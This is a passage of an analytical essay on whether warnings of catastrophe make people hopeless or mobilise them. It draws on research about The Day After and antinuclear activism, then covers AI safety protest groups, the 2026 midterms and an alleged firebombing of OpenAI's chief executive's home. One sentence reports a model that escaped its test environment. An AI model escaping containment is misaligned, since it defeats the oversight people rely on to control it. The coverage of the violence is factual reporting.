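On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear war that destroys Kansas City and leaves the survivors to die of radiation sickness. More than 80 million Americans watched it, according to *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), and many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race.

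Steyaert (1985), by contrast, predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. This is the hopelessness claim, and the film fits the definition of a doom message better than most of the texts in the climate and AI experiments.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards.

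| What they measured | Change after the broadcast |
| --- | --- |
| Feelings about nuclear war | More passive |
| Expected chance of surviving one | Lower |
| Wish to survive one | Weaker |
| Belief that one's own political actions help prevent war | Weaker |
| Intention to take part in antinuclear activities | Stronger, especially among viewers |

Steyaert was right that people would come away gloomier, but wrong about their intentions. Although they were less sure that they could make a difference, more of them meant to try. A larger *p* may have outweighed the smaller *e*, and nuclear war did become a more salient issue.

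Viewers also had a remedy available, though the film didn't offer one. The film-makers at first said they took no position on nuclear weapons policy, but the film's defenders and critics both insisted that it argued for a freeze. Viewers who wanted to act knew which campaign to join. By contrast, most people who hear a doom message about AI couldn't name a campaign or a bill.

The television film *The Day After* barely changed opinion about the nuclear freeze, which voters had already approved in ballot measures. Schofield and Pavelchak complain that reports of opinion polls, which concentrated on government policy, gave the impression that the film had little effect. Viewers' intentions to get involved rose, whereas hopelessness should have reduced involvement before it reduced support.

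It is hard to say how much of this the film caused. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the controversy in the press, so non-viewers can't serve as a control group. In the same week, new American missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which could have frightened anyone who followed the news. People who told a survey they intended to join a campaign also may not have done so.

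The film may also have been less harrowing than its reputation suggests. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), researchers telephoned parents the night after the broadcast and found that it had not upset their children very much overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones, as the researchers had predicted, because children need some understanding of nuclear war to be frightened by the idea as well as the pictures.

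### Who became an activist

If hopelessness keeps people out of politics, activists should be more confident than other people that action works. Studies of the antinuclear movement only partly support this.

Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000), in *The correlates of antinuclear activism*, adapted the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people do by their attitude to an act, the approval they expect from others and their confidence that they can do it. They asked participants about all three in relation to nuclear weapons, then gave them several opportunities to take antinuclear action. Participants' attitudes predicted both their intentions and their actions, but their sense of efficacy predicted neither.

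*Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* reports a survey of 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, perceived threat and "tactical efficacy", the belief that particular tactics work, distinguished activists from inactive people. So did knowledge of the subject, a feeling of moral responsibility and the influence of other people. The belief that people can collectively control the outcome did not distinguish the two groups.

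The two studies may conflict because they used different methods. Fox-Cardamone's group estimated the effect of efficacy after controlling for people's attitudes to protesting. People who think protest is futile probably have a less favorable attitude to it, so this control could hide part of efficacy's effect. The group also offered people opportunities to act straight after a questionnaire, and people may do something that takes only a moment without considering whether it will end the arms race.

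The finding on collective control is more interesting for AI. Peace activists were apparently no surer than their neighbours that the public could control the arms race, but they thought certain tactics were worth using. Some of the climate marchers in Marlon's research had a similar outlook. Neither study shows whether people held these beliefs before they became activists. Activists learn about the threat from other activists, and people who have given their time to a campaign have a motive to believe that its tactics work.

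### The Hiroshima objection

Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a film that raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public, but they advise against leading with extinction, which makes the film an awkward case for them. They also say that every schoolchild knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that people who remembered the war built the anti-nuclear movement of the 1950s and 1960s, which led to arms treaties. No city has suffered an AI catastrophe, so in their view AI campaigners have nothing comparable to draw on.

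The objection is strong as far as belief in the danger goes. Focus groups took AI catastrophe much more seriously once Engagious told them about a model that had escaped its test environment, and an event on the scale of Hiroshima would presumably persuade far more people. But a precedent mostly raises *p*. It doesn't make people think a treaty will work, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki people could as easily have concluded that governments would use the bomb again.

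The freeze had another advantage that AI safety campaigners could copy more easily. It was a single demand, short enough to print on a ballot paper, that voters could support without understanding missiles. The demands of AI safety groups range from annual reports to a worldwide halt.

### AI activism since 2023

The AI groups are only a few years old. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has many local chapters and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, which demonstrated on Capitol Hill and met members of Congress in April 2026. Two former PauseAI members founded Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to break the law peacefully and PauseAI would not. Stop AI has protested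 at OpenAI's offices, and one founder went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) covers the history of both groups.

Goldman describes nothing like the 1982 crowd in New York, and Trippenbach's group argue that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass mobilisation by late 2025. They also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Center for AI Safety's statement, the pause letter and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

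Looking something up takes only a few seconds, but it is an action, so these search figures are a useful check on the polls, in which a majority said they were worried. They suggest that the early warnings didn't hold people's attention. They don't suggest despair, because someone who had just learned that humanity may be doomed would probably look it up even if they thought the situation was hopeless. Low interest is a simpler explanation, and Olson's free-rider argument explains why even interested people might leave the marching to others.

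Donations are also a poor guide to the public's mood, because a few large donors supply much of the money. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main political fundraising operation for AI safety. Researchers can't learn from a company's gift whether ordinary people think action is worthwhile.

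Supporter lists need similar care, because any group can add names by advertising. Build American AI, which campaigns on the industry's side, claims more than 500,000 supporters, and Transformer found that it had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. A growing list may reflect a bigger advertising budget rather than a more hopeful public.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

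The American midterms were the first national elections in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums), had collected more than $50 million by the early primaries to support candidates it called "pro-AI". Public First backed candidates who favoured safeguards. By late October, Sledge (2026) had reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's groups had changed tactics because voters in both parties disliked AI.

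AI super PACs still did badly. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans they backed had lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the vote. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million on those losses and $28.3 million on the wins.

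These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they look. About $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, so most of the spending had nothing to do with AI. Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed Republicans would have lost many races whatever it campaigned on.

Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. Fairshake, the largest crypto group, could claim to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. The pro-safety groups had a good election, but crediting them with influence would also require excluding safe seats from their record.

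Voters in some places had AI on their minds during the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But the newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, a list that does not include extinction.

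The result rules out the most extreme version of the hopelessness claim, but it doesn't prove that Americans stayed engaged after years of alarm. Politicians in both parties thought they could win votes by promising to restrain AI, and they probably would not have thought so if worried people had stopped voting. But neither ballots nor polls show which voters were hopeful and which had given up on preventing extinction and chose a candidate because of their electricity bills.

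### Despair and violence

Tausch's surveys of students and Muslims suggested that people who lose faith in ordinary politics may turn to extreme acts instead of withdrawing. Industry figures argued that this happened in April 2026, when someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers".

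The fullest official account is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

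Police found a three-part document on him. In the first part, according to Villalobos, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, said that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

If the affidavit is accurate, fear of extinction was part of his stated motive, but it is much less clear whether hopelessness was. Reporters from Longview Investigations, who make a podcast about AI, had interviewed him in January, after he asked on Stop AI's online forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He told them that advanced AI would probably end the human race, but that people would band together to stop it if they knew what he knew. Asked whether someone should kill Altman,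 he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent".

At that point he had a very high *p* and believed that collective action could work. Three months later he allegedly tried to inspire others by example, which also implies some hope that they would follow. He may have lost faith in lawful campaigning in between, as Tausch's findings would suggest. In December he had posted on PauseAI's public server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which reads like impatience rather than despair.

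His lawyers offer another explanation. They first said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, while San Francisco's district attorney said he had tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had ruled on his motive by then. Both accounts could be true, because a psychotic person's fears can come from what he reads.

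Observers drew opposite lessons. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the two protest groups critically, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame such acts on the existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. Neither has a comparison to support their view, because nobody knows what Moreno-Gama would have done if he had never watched a video about AI risk.

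PauseAI (2026) condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years, without any role in the group.

A cofounder of Stop AI comes closer to Tausch's pattern. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown him out over a disagreement about breaking the law. In late 2025 he reportedly suggested that Stop AI abandon nonviolence, and allegedly assaulted a colleague during the dispute. Soon afterwards, callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He then disappeared, so his reasons are unknown. Not every attack should be counted as a case of AI despair. Two people allegedly fired a gun at Altman's home a few days after the firebombing, and Futurism reported that their motive was unclear.

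If The Argument's poll is right, tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and there are one or two known cases of violence by people with that fear. Warnings therefore almost never lead to violence, though a single killing could do great harm, including to public sympathy for safety laws. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks peaceful protest has become more important since the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Tausch's surveys fit this idea, but protest groups could also make violence more likely, since they are where an angry person is most likely to meet others.
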